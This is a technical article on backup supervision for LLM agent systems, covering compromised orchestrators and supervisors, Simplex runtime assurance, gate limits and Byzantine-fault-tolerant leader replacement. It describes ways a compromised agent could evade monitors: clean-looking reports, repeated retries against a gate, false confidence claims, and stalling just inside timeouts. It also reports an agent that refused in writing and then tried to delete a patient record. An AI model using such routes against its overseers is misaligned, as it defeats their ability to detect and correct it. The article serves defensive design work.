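# Failover supervisors for AI agent systems: backup oversight when the controlling agent or its supervisor is compromised

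## What a backup supervisor is and what it must survive

A failover supervisor is a standby component that takes authority over a group of AI agents when the agent directing them, or the supervisor checking that agent, is no longer trustworthy. An AI agent here is a large language model (LLM) inside a software loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, the model reads the result, and the loop repeats. Most of the theory about backups for broken machinery comes from servers and control engineering. Agents add a case in which the component that needs replacing still runs and answers messages but works for the wrong party.

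A small software company, for example, might leave its releases to AI agents. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the task "fix this bug and ship the fix", splits it, assigns the parts to three worker agents and combines their results. One worker writes the patch, one runs the tests and a security scan, and one deploys the new version to the live servers. A supervisor is any component, AI or not, that checks agents and can block, stop or replace them. In this system, a supervisor sits between the four agents and their tools and must approve every irreversible action, especially the deployment. A second supervisor with the same powers is on another machine, switched off for now. The first is the primary, the component in charge, and the second is the standby, which is ready to replace it. Failover is the transfer of authority from primary to standby.

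The workflow comes from *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), which places a non-AI supervisor between an agent's reasoning and its actions. The supervisor is needed, according to the paper, because otherwise the LLM alone would decide whether to deploy, and the LLM is the part that misleading text in a bug report would influence.

### Three ways to lose control

If the orchestrator's process dies while the tests are running, that is a crash fault, a failure in which a component stops responding. The usual way to detect one is a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows a component is running. For example, a component might send a heartbeat every five seconds, with an alarm after three misses. In *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents write their own code, a monitor tracks heartbeats and errors, and a supervisor restarts only the crashed agent, from the state that agent last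 saved. After repeated crashes, the supervisor waits longer before each new attempt, up to an hour, on the assumption that an outage of something the agent depends on will usually end. This approach is sensible for crashes and coding errors, the only failures it is meant to handle.

Now suppose that the orchestrator keeps running, but text in a bug report has led it to pursue a release that the company does not want. This is compromise, a state in which a component still runs but serves an attacker's goal, or its own, instead of its operator's. The heartbeat continues because the process that sends it still works. The output may look normal too, since an attacker would presumably take care to hide the compromise. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a benchmark of orchestration failures, points out that even unintentional mistakes at this level are often silent, because a task sent to the wrong agent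 still comes back with a plausible answer.

In the theory of replicated computers, a component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending false information or telling different parties different things. For example, the orchestrator might show the supervisor a plan for a routine patch and send the release worker a different plan.

The third event, compromise of the supervisor, is the worst because the supervisor can block, stop and replace. It could approve the bad release and stop a healthy orchestrator while still sending heartbeats and clean reports. The standby or a person would then have to notice the problem. There seems to be no published test in which an AI standby took over from a compromised AI supervisor. Research on agent recovery deals almost entirely with crashes and unintentional errors, so any conclusions drawn from it about hostile control are inferences.

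Even a supervisor that merely stops working can go unnoticed. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested how LLM agents behave when their protection service fails. In one set of experiments, agents continued with weaker security after the fault in 314 cases and finished the task in 284 of them, so checking only for task completion would have missed most of these cases. The wording of the fault message made little difference. Agents continued with weaker security in 43 of 143 cases when the message reported an explicit failure, and in 48 of 142 when it gave the state as unknown.

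Official definitions have the same gap. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, says that *failover* happens "upon the failure or abnormal termination of the previously active system". "Failure" could be read to include compromise, since the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, a collection of US government terms, defines it as the inability of a component to perform its required functions, and a compromised supervisor is not performing them. But a broader definition does not give a system a way to detect the compromise.

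### Why so much hangs on the orchestrator

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Gradient Institute in Australia, makes the case for treating the orchestrator as a special danger. Only the orchestrator has the whole task and tracks its progress. If it splits the work badly or picks the wrong specialist, the error reaches every agent downstream. The workers generally cannot see the full task, so they are poorly placed to object. In the release system, the third worker is instructed to deploy version 2.4 but cannot see whether that version should exist.

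The report calls the orchestrator a "single point of control". *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) uses the same phrase and adds that this point must remain reliable. An orchestrator without a standby is also a single point of failure, a part whose loss brings down the whole system because it has no backup. Reid and colleagues recommend several checks, including a search for functions that have no backup.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced the failures of agent systems in four areas, including coding and web browsing, and found that they usually failed because the orchestrator lost track of the overall plan. Weak tools were a lesser problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), cites a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest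 single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

Besides being unreliable, agent systems are open to hostile influence. Experiments by Triedman and colleagues (2025) and by Wang and Mannby in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that content agents read while working can mislead the whole system, including the orchestrator.

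Removing the orchestrator may not solve the problem. *OMNI-LEAK* says that a central orchestrator makes oversight clearer, and Reid and colleagues warn that swarms of agents with no central controller are prone to groupthink. But a company that keeps its orchestrator needs a way to replace it if it is compromised.

### The four jobs of a failover design

Any failover design has to detect that the primary has failed or been compromised, specify who may order the switch, transfer authority and state to the standby, and prevent the old primary from exercising control.

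Methods for detecting unintentional errors are fairly well developed. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a control plane, a layer of software separate from the agents' ordinary work. Its detector uses the execution record, the results of validation checks, feedback from a verifier and the history of retries. A classifier then estimates what kind of failure has occurred, and the control plane chooses a recovery action within a fixed budget and checks the outcome. A compromised orchestrator complicates this process because some of the evidence passes through it.

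A detector can also miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. The AI supervisor in *ReplayRCA* (2026) faces both risks. Before each irreversible action by an office agent, it must either let the action proceed or replace it with another, and it may intervene only once per run. The supervisor is told that letting a mistake through counts against it, and so does breaking a run that would have succeeded. Both errors are more serious in failover, where a missed switch leaves a compromised primary in charge and a needless switch replaces a sound supervisor with a component that may have less context.

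The order to fail over must then come from the standby itself, an on-call engineer, a fixed rule, or a vote among several components. A vote needs a quorum, the number of votes required before a decision takes effect, and the right number depends on how many voters might send false information.

The transfer to the standby has two parts, authority and state. Transferring authority means that the deployment server must accept the standby's approvals and the workers must obey its orders to stop. State is everything the standby needs to carry on, such as the current plan, the test results and the approvals already given.

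How much state has to move depends on the kind of standby. In FOLDOC's *failover* entry, from a dictionary of computing, a hot standby is continuously active and shares the work, while a warm standby is ready to become active at short notice. For a supervisor, what matters is how much the standby already holds when it takes over:

- A hot standby receives every message and action as it happens, so at the moment of the switch it is fully up to date. It should not share the work in the dictionary's sense, or at least not the power to approve, because then the company has two supervisors from the start.
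- A warm standby is running and has a recent copy of the state, perhaps ten minutes old. It must catch up on the rest.
- A cold standby is a program on a disk. It begins with its instructions and whatever log or backup it can find.

A hot standby is usually the best choice for handling crashes. After a compromise, it is less clear which kind is best, because a hot standby has already read whatever text misled the primary, while a cold standby won't have read it until it opens the log.

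The restored state may also fail to match what has happened in the world. Suppose the primary approved the deployment and the worker carried it out, but the primary crashed before recording that it was done. The standby starts from the last save, finds an approved patch that is apparently not live, and orders the deployment again. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ACRFence, a proposal for handling this mismatch between an agent's restored state and the effects it has already had on outside tools. ACRFence logs these effects and compares each new call with the log by meaning, to distinguish a replayed call from a deliberate new action. With many agents, there may be no complete record to restore. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues count it as a risk factor when plans and decisions are scattered across the contexts of several agents.

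Compromise makes this worse because the old primary wrote part of the record. Restarting from saved state, as in *Wactorz*, is the right response to a crash, but if that state includes the misleading bug report, restarting can bring the compromise back.

The last job is fencing, which means cutting off a replaced primary so that its later commands have no effect. In the release system, the deployment server would stop accepting the old supervisor's credentials. Asking the old supervisor to stand down is not enough, because a compromised supervisor may ignore the request. Without fencing, the company risks split-brain, where two components both act as the primary. One supervisor could block the release while the other approves it, and the worker would follow whichever message arrived last. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* describes a similar but smaller problem, in which two agents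 hold the same lock and so both use a deployment slot meant for one.

Agents are harder to fence than servers because they can start other agents. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after someone terminates the supervisor that launched them. Their first remedy is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that stops also signals its sub-agents to stop. This works if the orchestrator cooperates, but a compromised one could withhold the signal. That leaves the report's other two remedies, a time limit on each agent's life and a limit on how many may run. The report also notes that revoking a permission must interrupt agents in the middle of a task, since a check at the start would miss a later revocation.

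While this happens, the system needs to wait in a safe state, which is a condition operators can leave it in without causing harm. This is easy here because the old version can keep serving customers while the workers pause and nobody deploys anything. It would be harder halfway through a change to the customer database.

### The regress of supervisors

Whoever can trigger the switch has power over the system, so an attacker can target the trigger. At the software company, if the orchestrator may call for a new supervisor, a compromised orchestrator can replace an honest one. If the primary supervisor must consent to its own replacement, a compromised primary will refuse. If the standby may promote itself, an attacker can target the standby instead of the primary, and the standby probably gets less scrutiny because it is idle most of the time. The company could give control of the switch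 to another component, but that component would also need oversight.

Adding more AI monitors does not end the regress. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) recommends monitor agents but warns that each depends on the robustness of its underlying model, and that attackers who learn how a monitor works may try to evade it. If the monitor and the agent it monitors run on the same model, a single cause can also disable both, which is known as a common-cause failure. Using different models helps less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

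A person could decide when to switch to the backup supervisor. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to have real authority to stop an agent, revoke its tools or roll back its work. They also describe how the volume of agent activity tires reviewers until they approve by reflex, and they suggest adding known-bad outputs to the review queue to test whether reviewers catch them. The same kind of test would suit a person who has to order a failover perhaps once a year.

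The trigger could also be a fixed rule, with no AI model that someone could mislead. The supervisor in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, for example, uses a Petri net, a mathematical model of which steps may follow which. It can block a deployment that comes before its approval or an attempt to reuse an approval. But it checks the order of steps and not their purpose, so it lets through a permitted call that carries a stolen password in its arguments, a limit the paper acknowledges.

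The remaining option is to give the trigger authority only to stop the system. It would move the system to a safe state and leave the choice of a new primary to someone else. An attacker who takes control of this trigger couldn't use it to ship a malicious release, but could repeatedly halt legitimate ones. A company whose releases stop three times a week will probably disconnect the trigger.

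## Simplex: a simple verified controller takes over from a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, uses a fixed rule to trigger failover. A complex controller that nobody can fully check runs a machine until it is about to push the machine into danger. A simpler, proven controller then takes over and keeps the machine working, though perhaps less efficiently.

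The best-known statement of the idea is a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The architecture grew out of research on radar and feedback control in 1992 and 1993. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade a factory's software without shutting the factory down.

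The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and act on the majority's output. This helped with a broken computer but not with a bug, since every copy had it. It also made upgrades difficult. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, those two outvoted the third even when the upgrade had introduced a bug. Sha and colleagues let the programs differ, provided that each one keeps the plant within stated limits. One of their comparisons is an oxygen mask, which is much worse than a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

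Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. According to the researchers, these changes could improve control of the pendulum but never degrade it.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorter correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They run the fast one behind a small verified program that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast sorter finishes, the verified program checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the list is out of order, or the fast sorter misses its deadline, the slow sorter sorts the list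 instead. The result is correct whatever the fast sorter does, even if a person takes its place. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, treats Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

### The switching rule

A controller is harder to check than a sorter, because often nobody can tell whether a given steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to treat a command as safe to execute if it will leave the machine in a condition that the simple controller can stabilise. His real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

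Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, set out the three parts for a delivery robot:

- The high-performance controller, here a neural network trained by trial and error, comes with no guarantees. It is the primary.
- The high-assurance controller is a simpler path-following method with known stability properties. It is the standby, or fallback.
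- The decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the wheels. It does the supervisor's job.

At each step, the decision module predicts the state the robot would be in after following the primary's command for one control period. If the fallback could recover from that state, the module lets the command through. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while the robot is still in a state it can recover from. Jäger and colleagues define the recoverable region as the states from which the fallback is sure to stabilise the robot, excluding any that break a safety limit. Their robot drives on a pavement two metres wide, so its limit is one metre from the planned path.

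Take a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the brakes give 5 m/s², and the decision module checks every 0.1 s. The worst the controller can do is accelerate fully. In one more period of that, the car covers

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and reaches 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes

20.2² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 40.8 m.

So the fallback must take over once the obstacle is within about 42.8 m. Braking immediately from 20 m/s would take 40 m, and the other 2.8 m allows for one more turn by the untrusted controller.

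The calculation is the same whether the controller is accelerating because it has a bug, because an attacker has taken it over, or because it is working correctly and is about to brake by itself. The decision module doesn't need to diagnose the cause. This matters when the controller is compromised, because it can't keep control by appearing to work normally. But the rule protects only the limit that engineers wrote down. At 60 m from the obstacle, a hijacked controller still controls the car and could drive it to the wrong city without breaking that limit.

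The decision module also has to use the right numbers. With a check only once a second, the takeover distance grows to 69.4 m. If a wet road cuts braking to 4 m/s² and the module still uses 5, a car that starts to brake 42.8 m from the obstacle hits it at about 7.6 m/s.

Simplex also handles two other failover jobs, informing the standby and fencing the primary. Sha and colleagues point out that each controller can sample the state of the plant for itself, so the standby does not need the primary's account. A compromised primary therefore can't mislead the standby with a false record, although an attacker could still tamper with the sensors. For fencing, the 1995 design lets the untrusted programs in a module with a safety unit reach the rest of the system only through that trusted unit, which can lock them out. The safety unit can also have higher priority on the processor, so that a runaway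 program can't use up the time the safety unit needs to act.

### Switching back

Jäger and colleagues set two conditions for returning control to the primary. The predicted state must be inside the recoverable region, and the fallback must have been in control for a minimum period, the dwell time, so that the system can settle. Without this wait, control might switch rapidly back and forth, which can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

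Neither condition concerns the health of the primary. That is reasonable for a neural network that made one bad move in an unusual spot, but less so for a compromised orchestrator, which would regain its authority as soon as the situation had stabilized. Sha and colleagues had a stricter procedure for installing new software. The new program first receives live data and computes outputs that the system monitors but does not use, and it gains control only once those outputs have settled. A similar trial would suit a replacement orchestrator, but an attacker could behave well throughout it, so somebody would still have to find out what went wrong with the old one.

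### When nobody has verified the fallback

A provably safe fallback is hard to build for many systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs.

At each step, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller, which is also unverified, extends it into a sequence of commands meant to end in a safe state. The decision module then simulates the sequence. If the system stays within its limits throughout, and would remain within them if the last command repeated forever, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

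In the safety proof, the system starts with a permanently safe sequence in store, and the decision module replaces it only with another, so the system always has one. The proof holds for any output from the two controllers, which in principle includes hostile output, though Mehmood and colleagues write about faulty controllers. It requires the decision module, its model of the system and its information about the current state to be correct.

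A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe but would be useless, so a second theorem covers when the primary keeps control. A command is recoverable if a permanently safe sequence exists from every state it could lead to. The primary stays in control the whole time if it issues only recoverable commands, the backup controller always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the module always accepts that sequence.

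Control can return to the complex controller as soon as a new proposal passes the check. In a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle, the module fell back on its stored commands 10 times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7. In another simulation, neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart controlled three F-16s. On their own, they let two of the aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, against a required minimum of 1,500. With 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. These are good results for controllers that make mistakes, but none of the controllers was trying to cause a collision.

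The method is attractive for AI supervision because the orchestrator and its standby could both be untrusted language models. But it needs an accurate model of the system and a state in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. A car can pull over and stop, but aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying them in non-intersecting circles until a person can intervene.

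### When the gate cannot tell two situations apart

Classic Simplex assumes that the decision module has complete information about the system's state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, draft) examines what happens when the module has only partial information.

One encouraging finding is that the limit on the probability of a violation is the same for every controller, even if an adversary swaps in a different one halfway through. This assumes that the gate computes a set of permitted actions containing nothing unsafe, that the controller cannot bypass the gate, and that the fallback is soundly designed.

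The trouble starts when two situations look alike to the gate but call for different decisions. An action is safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. Let α be the chance that the gate permits something unsafe in the bad situation, and β the chance that it refuses the safe action in the good one. Let δ measure how well the gate's information separates the two, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Wan and colleagues prove that

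α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The gate's decision depends only on the information it receives, so its chance of permitting the action differs between the two situations by at most δ. That chance is at least 1 − β in the good situation and at most α in the bad one, and the inequality follows.

In the software company's release system, the two situations might be a clean patch and a patch with a backdoor that the tests and security scan rarely reveal. If δ is 0.1, any supervisor with the same evidence, however sophisticated, must refuse at least 85% of clean patches to pass no more than 5% of bad ones.

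The company has three options. It can rule out the bad situation in advance, for example by preventing unreviewed code from entering the build. It can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as running the patch on an isolated copy with no customer data. Or it can abandon the patch, hand over control to the fallback and keep the old version running.

Wan and colleagues also identify a weakness in gates that test each proposal separately. Suppose such a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals, and a controller whose proposals are all unsafe keeps trying until one passes. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. This can happen without bad intent, because LLM agents normally retry. If the gate makes the same error every time, retrying makes no difference, so the true figure depends on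 the gate. Skipping the check when the model reports high confidence would also let a hostile model bypass the gate by claiming to be confident.

They recover classic Simplex as the special case with full information, one proposal per step and a fixed rule. Their theorems assume a single gate, so an agent system with separate gates for its email, code and bank account would need further analysis.

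### What is a safe state for a software agent?

The state of an agent that edits files has no short description like a car's position and speed, but Sha and colleagues also considered systems whose states are separate steps. They measured such a system's safety margin as the smallest number of hazardous states it must pass through between normal operation and harm. Their example is a child-proof medicine cap, which you have to push down before it will turn. Moving a file to a recycling bin before erasing it gives an agent system the same sort of margin.

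For a file-editing agent, the state would be the contents of every file it can change, plus whatever it has sent elsewhere. The state is recoverable if a snapshot outside the agent's reach can restore every file and nothing confidential has left the machine. The fallback can then be a short program that withdraws the agent's write access and restores the snapshot, which engineers could realistically verify. Before each action, the decision module would check whether the state would still be recoverable afterwards. Rewriting a thousand files would pass this check, but deleting the snapshot or emailing a password would fail it.

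A calculation similar to the braking one can limit losses from a payments agent. Suppose a company can tolerate a loss of $10,000 and no single payment may exceed $500. The relevant state is the total of payments that the bank can no longer recall. If this total is checked before each payment, the fallback must freeze the account once the total passes $9,500. If three agents can each make a payment between checks, the threshold drops to $8,500. The limit works against both bugs and theft, but a thief can still take the first $9,500 because the rule limits the loss without establishing that any payment is legitimate.

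Stopping can also cause harm. Freezing an account may cause a missed payroll, and restoring yesterday's snapshot of a customer database erases today's orders. In such cases the fallback needs to do more than stop, and each added function makes it harder to verify.

*Soteria* (2026) proposes a partial solution. Blocking an action can come too late if earlier actions have already left an agent in a state it cannot recover from, so Soteria checks a whole plan against written rules before the agent calls any tool. A monitor checks each call again during execution. If full verification fails after a fixed number of repairs, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for protection, which would be worrying in a physical system.

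*VReAct* (2026) treats halting with a stated reason as the safe outcome. In its pilot study, no agent without verification ended a run by refusing to answer. Fixed checks made refusal possible, but some wrong answers passed all of them, for instance when the evidence concerned a different person or thing. Only an AI judge, which is not a verified component, caught those answers.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. It counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions, so a model that has not worked out what is wrong can still pass by recommending one of them. It also records whether each proposed action is reversible and what the fallback is. Misra and colleagues borrow the separation of roles from Simplex but state that they do not inherit its guarantees.

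### GURU and the papers that call the problem open

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) extend Simplex from one control loop to a hierarchy of AI agents. They work for MSBAI, and GURU is the company's own product. The agents handle engineering tasks such as simulating airflow around aircraft and watching for collisions in orbit. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine acts as the decision module, and a validated physics solver or an established algorithm serves as the verified tier.

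Before a consequential action reaches a tool, the rules engine checks units, permitted ranges, preconditions and safety limits. Depending on how serious a violation is, the engine blocks the action, ranks it lower, starts a fallback or refers the action to a person. Language models only turn people's requests into structured records and help people review evidence.

The main evidence for the rules engine comes from an experiment in which the developers switched off one component at a time. Without the rules, a measure of the simulation grids' quality fell from 98% to 85% across 312 aircraft surfaces. Switching off either of two learned components reduced quality even more. The experiment used an older version of the grid generator and did not test a takeover from a failing or hostile agent. Some of the protection is also still a design. Grosvenor and colleagues describe a path that hands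 control to a validated fallback when an agent meets unfamiliar inputs, but they say only that each agent "is designed to be" wrapped in it.

The larger difficulty is that GURU works on questions that a solver can answer using physics, such as whether two satellites will pass too close to each other. No comparable solver can determine whether a company wants a particular patch or whether an invoice is genuine.

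Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, call adapting Simplex and related safety methods to language models an open question. Their experiments show why it is better to apply a rule to an agent's actions than to trust what it writes. They asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent refused in writing, then read the database file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. Yu and colleagues saw similar sequences in several models. They propose a supervision layer that compares stated intentions with actions and can end a run. In a simulation on recorded runs, the layer caught the violations they had observed, but it has never had to take over from a live agent.

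In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that no single gate can be enough, because different checks must happen at different times. The system should check whether a plan matches the user's intent before the agent observes its environment. It can check whether conditions are suitable only after the agent observes them, and whether movements are physically safe only while the agent acts. They also point out that one established method, which corrects a learned controller's unsafe actions, requires knowing how actions affect safety, and that nobody knows this for the environments where LLM agents work. This is a position paper and does not test its argument. The argument seems strongest for robots, since an agent that pays invoices has no movements to check, but the point about missing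 knowledge applies to both. They list groups of agents as an unsolved problem.

Simplex was already difficult to apply to groups of interacting components before language models. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from assumptions about the components around it. In the release system, restoring a snapshot is safe only if no other worker is deploying from those files at that moment. A compromised orchestrator could violate that assumption by having another worker deploy during the restore.

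In their research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still choose Simplex as the bottom layer of protection for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. They leave some challenges open, including writing the specification and ensuring that the checker's simplified description matches the real world. Both are harder for agents doing office work than for drones.

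Even a perfect specification would leave the decision module without a backup. Sha requires that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches to it. This is hard to guarantee against an attacker, as the Triton malware showed when it targeted an industrial safety controller. The 1995 design anticipated some hostile control. It grouped three computers, with one in charge and the other two able to vote it out. Sha and colleagues claimed that the group could withstand a malicious user with full administrator rights, provided the attack stayed on one machine.

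## Voting out a faulty leader: from replicated servers to LLM agents

Sha and colleagues needed three computers because with only two, there is no way to tell which one is compromised. Suppose the software company's deployment server receives a signed message from each of its two supervisors accusing the other. It would receive the same two messages whichever supervisor was lying, so any rule for choosing which supervisor to trust would pick the liar in one of the two cases.

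With a third supervisor, the company can take a majority vote. This can work in a factory, where computers run to fixed deadlines and a late answer counts as a fault. Over the internet, a late answer may come from a healthy machine with a slow connection. The group can't wait for all three votes, so it has to act on two, and a compromised supervisor can exploit this by sending conflicting votes. Suppose supervisor A votes to approve a release, B votes to block it, and C is compromised. C sends A a vote to approve and B a vote to block. If the messages between A and B are slow, each counts two votes for its own side and acts on them, a failure called split-brain.

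### How many supervisors a vote needs

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, usually called PBFT, that keeps working when machines send false messages of this kind, even on a network with unpredictable delays. PBFT runs the same program on several machines, called replicas, which start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order.

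Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, the longer version from 2002, derive the number of replicas it needs. Let n be the number of replicas and f the largest number that may be faulty at once. The group can't wait for more than n − f answers, because f replicas may never reply. Suppose n − f replicas record a decision, and someone later asks n − f replicas what the decision was. The two sets share at least

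(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

members. The replicas that didn't reply may have been healthy but slow, so all f faulty ones could be in this overlap. That leaves n − 3f honest members who know the decision. At least one is necessary, so

n − 3f ≥ 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

With 3f + 1 replicas, a quorum is 2f + 1, and any two quorums share at least f + 1 members.

To survive one compromised supervisor, the company needs four supervisors and quorums of three. If A, B and C approved a release while B, C and D blocked it, B and C would both have to vote both ways. Only one of them can be compromised, and an honest supervisor doesn't vote both ways, so the two decisions can't both pass. Surviving two compromised supervisors takes seven supervisors and quorums of five, and surviving 12 takes 37 supervisors.

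### How PBFT replaces its leader

One replica, the primary or leader, puts incoming requests in order. It sends the others a numbered proposal for each request, and they tell one another which proposal they received. A replica treats a request as prepared once it has the leader's proposal and 2f matching messages from other replicas. If the leader proposes a patch to some supervisors and a rollback to others under the same number, they can't both be prepared, for the reason just given. The replicas then exchange a second round of messages, called commits, and each executes the request once it has 2f + 1 of them. The deployment server, the client here, acts when f + 1 supervisors send it the same result, since at least one of them must be honest.

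If the leader stalls, the client sends its request to every replica, and the replacement begins. Castro and Liskov call each leader's term a view and number the views in order:

1. Each replica starts a timer when it receives a request that it has yet to execute. If the timer expires, the replica stops accepting the current leader's proposals and sends everyone a view-change message.
2. That message carries proof of the replica's state. It includes 2f + 1 signed messages certifying its last checkpoint, or saved state. For every request prepared since then, it adds the leader's signed proposal and the 2f matching messages.
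3. The next leader is the replica whose number equals the new view number modulo the number of replicas. With supervisors numbered 0 to 3, view 5 belongs to supervisor 1.
4. The new leader collects valid view-change messages from 2f other replicas and adds its own. It sends the whole set to everyone, along with proposals for all the requests that the group must finish. Where a number has no prepared request, it proposes one that does nothing.
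5. The other replicas repeat the new leader's calculation from the attached messages and reject the result if it differs. They then vote again on the unfinished requests, but they don't execute any request twice.

No completed decision is lost in the handover. If any honest replica has executed a request, at least f + 1 honest replicas had prepared it. The new leader has messages from 2f + 1 replicas. These two groups add up to 3f + 2, one more than the total number of replicas, so at least one honest replica belongs to both. Its view-change message brings proof of the prepared request into the new view.

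This solves several problems that a single standby has with a compromised primary. The old leader can't invent a history for its successor, because its account of events counts for little without other replicas' signatures. The replicas can also replace it without its consent. One compromised replica can't force a change by raising false alarms, because a change takes f + 1 view-change messages. Nobody can rig the choice of successor, although an attacker can work out which machine is next and attack it in advance. At most f leaders in a row can be faulty, and each failed attempt doubles the time replicas wait before trying the next one.

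Fencing, which stops a replaced leader's commands from taking effect, requires almost no extra mechanism here. Honest replicas in the new view ignore proposals from the old one, so the old leader can send commands but can't gather a quorum for them. Fencing fails if the deployment server still accepts an approval from the old leader alone.

The proof covers hostile control, but the 1999 experiments did not test it. Castro and Liskov ran a file server on PBFT and found it only 3% slower than an ordinary one. Their software did not yet include view changes, so they measured the system only with a working leader.

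PBFT also doesn't check whether a request is wise. If a misled orchestrator has permission to request a release and asks for a bad one, the replicas will still agree on when to process it. Castro and Liskov make the same point about a faulty client that writes garbage to a shared file, and they address it by restricting what each client may do. The protocol doesn't keep requests confidential either. All four supervisors need to read each request, so customer data could leak from any of them.

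The 2002 paper also describes proactive recovery, which restores every replica at regular intervals, including those nobody suspects. The group can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime, provided fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty within any one short window, which can be a few minutes. Proactive recovery can therefore remove a compromise that nobody has noticed, as long as the restored state doesn't reintroduce it.

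### The leader that is just fast enough

In PBFT, replicas wait for a timer to expire before replacing a leader, so a compromised leader can keep its position by acting just within the limit. If the limit is ten seconds, it could let one request through every nine seconds and delay the rest. Such a system is close to useless, but Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) observe in *Prime* that it is still "correct" by the traditional standard, because its answers are right and eventually arrive.

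In the same year, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, found that a single faulty client or server could make PBFT and three later protocols virtually unusable. According to the slides for their talk, *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*, PBFT handled 62,000 operations a second at its best and about 1,000 with a faulty leader. With a faulty replica that wasn't the leader, it handled only 250.

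Clement and colleagues' protocol, Aardvark, sets the leader a minimum rate of work and keeps raising it, so that even an honest leader eventually loses the position, and a slow one loses it sooner. This makes Aardvark somewhat slower when there are no faults, and they report a peak within 40% of the best existing protocol. But with a broad range of faults injected, it still handled between 11,706 and 38,667 requests a second. Prime limits the delay directly. Its servers measure delays on the network, calculate from them how quickly a leader should respond, and replace one that takes longer.

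A shorter timer exposes the system to a different attack. Castro and Liskov warn that when a system relies on timing for correctness, an attacker can slow down a healthy machine until the others exclude it, which is usually easier than breaking into it. In PBFT, this attack can delay decisions but can't make the group reach contradictory ones.

Time limits are probably harder to set for LLM supervisors. A file server does roughly the same work each time, so an unusual delay stands out. A model may need three seconds for one plan and three minutes for another, so a limit generous enough for the slow plans would also let a hostile leader delay the quick ones. The company approves perhaps ten releases a day and would hardly notice lost throughput, but it would notice if security patches always took until the next morning.

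### Removing the leader

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, avoid the problem by having no leader. They criticise two earlier systems in which LLM agents vote on a leader's answer. If several malicious agents lead in a row, each wastes a round, and rounds are slow when every participant has to query a model. A mediocre answer can also win, because the agents vote on the leader's proposal without comparing it with the alternatives.

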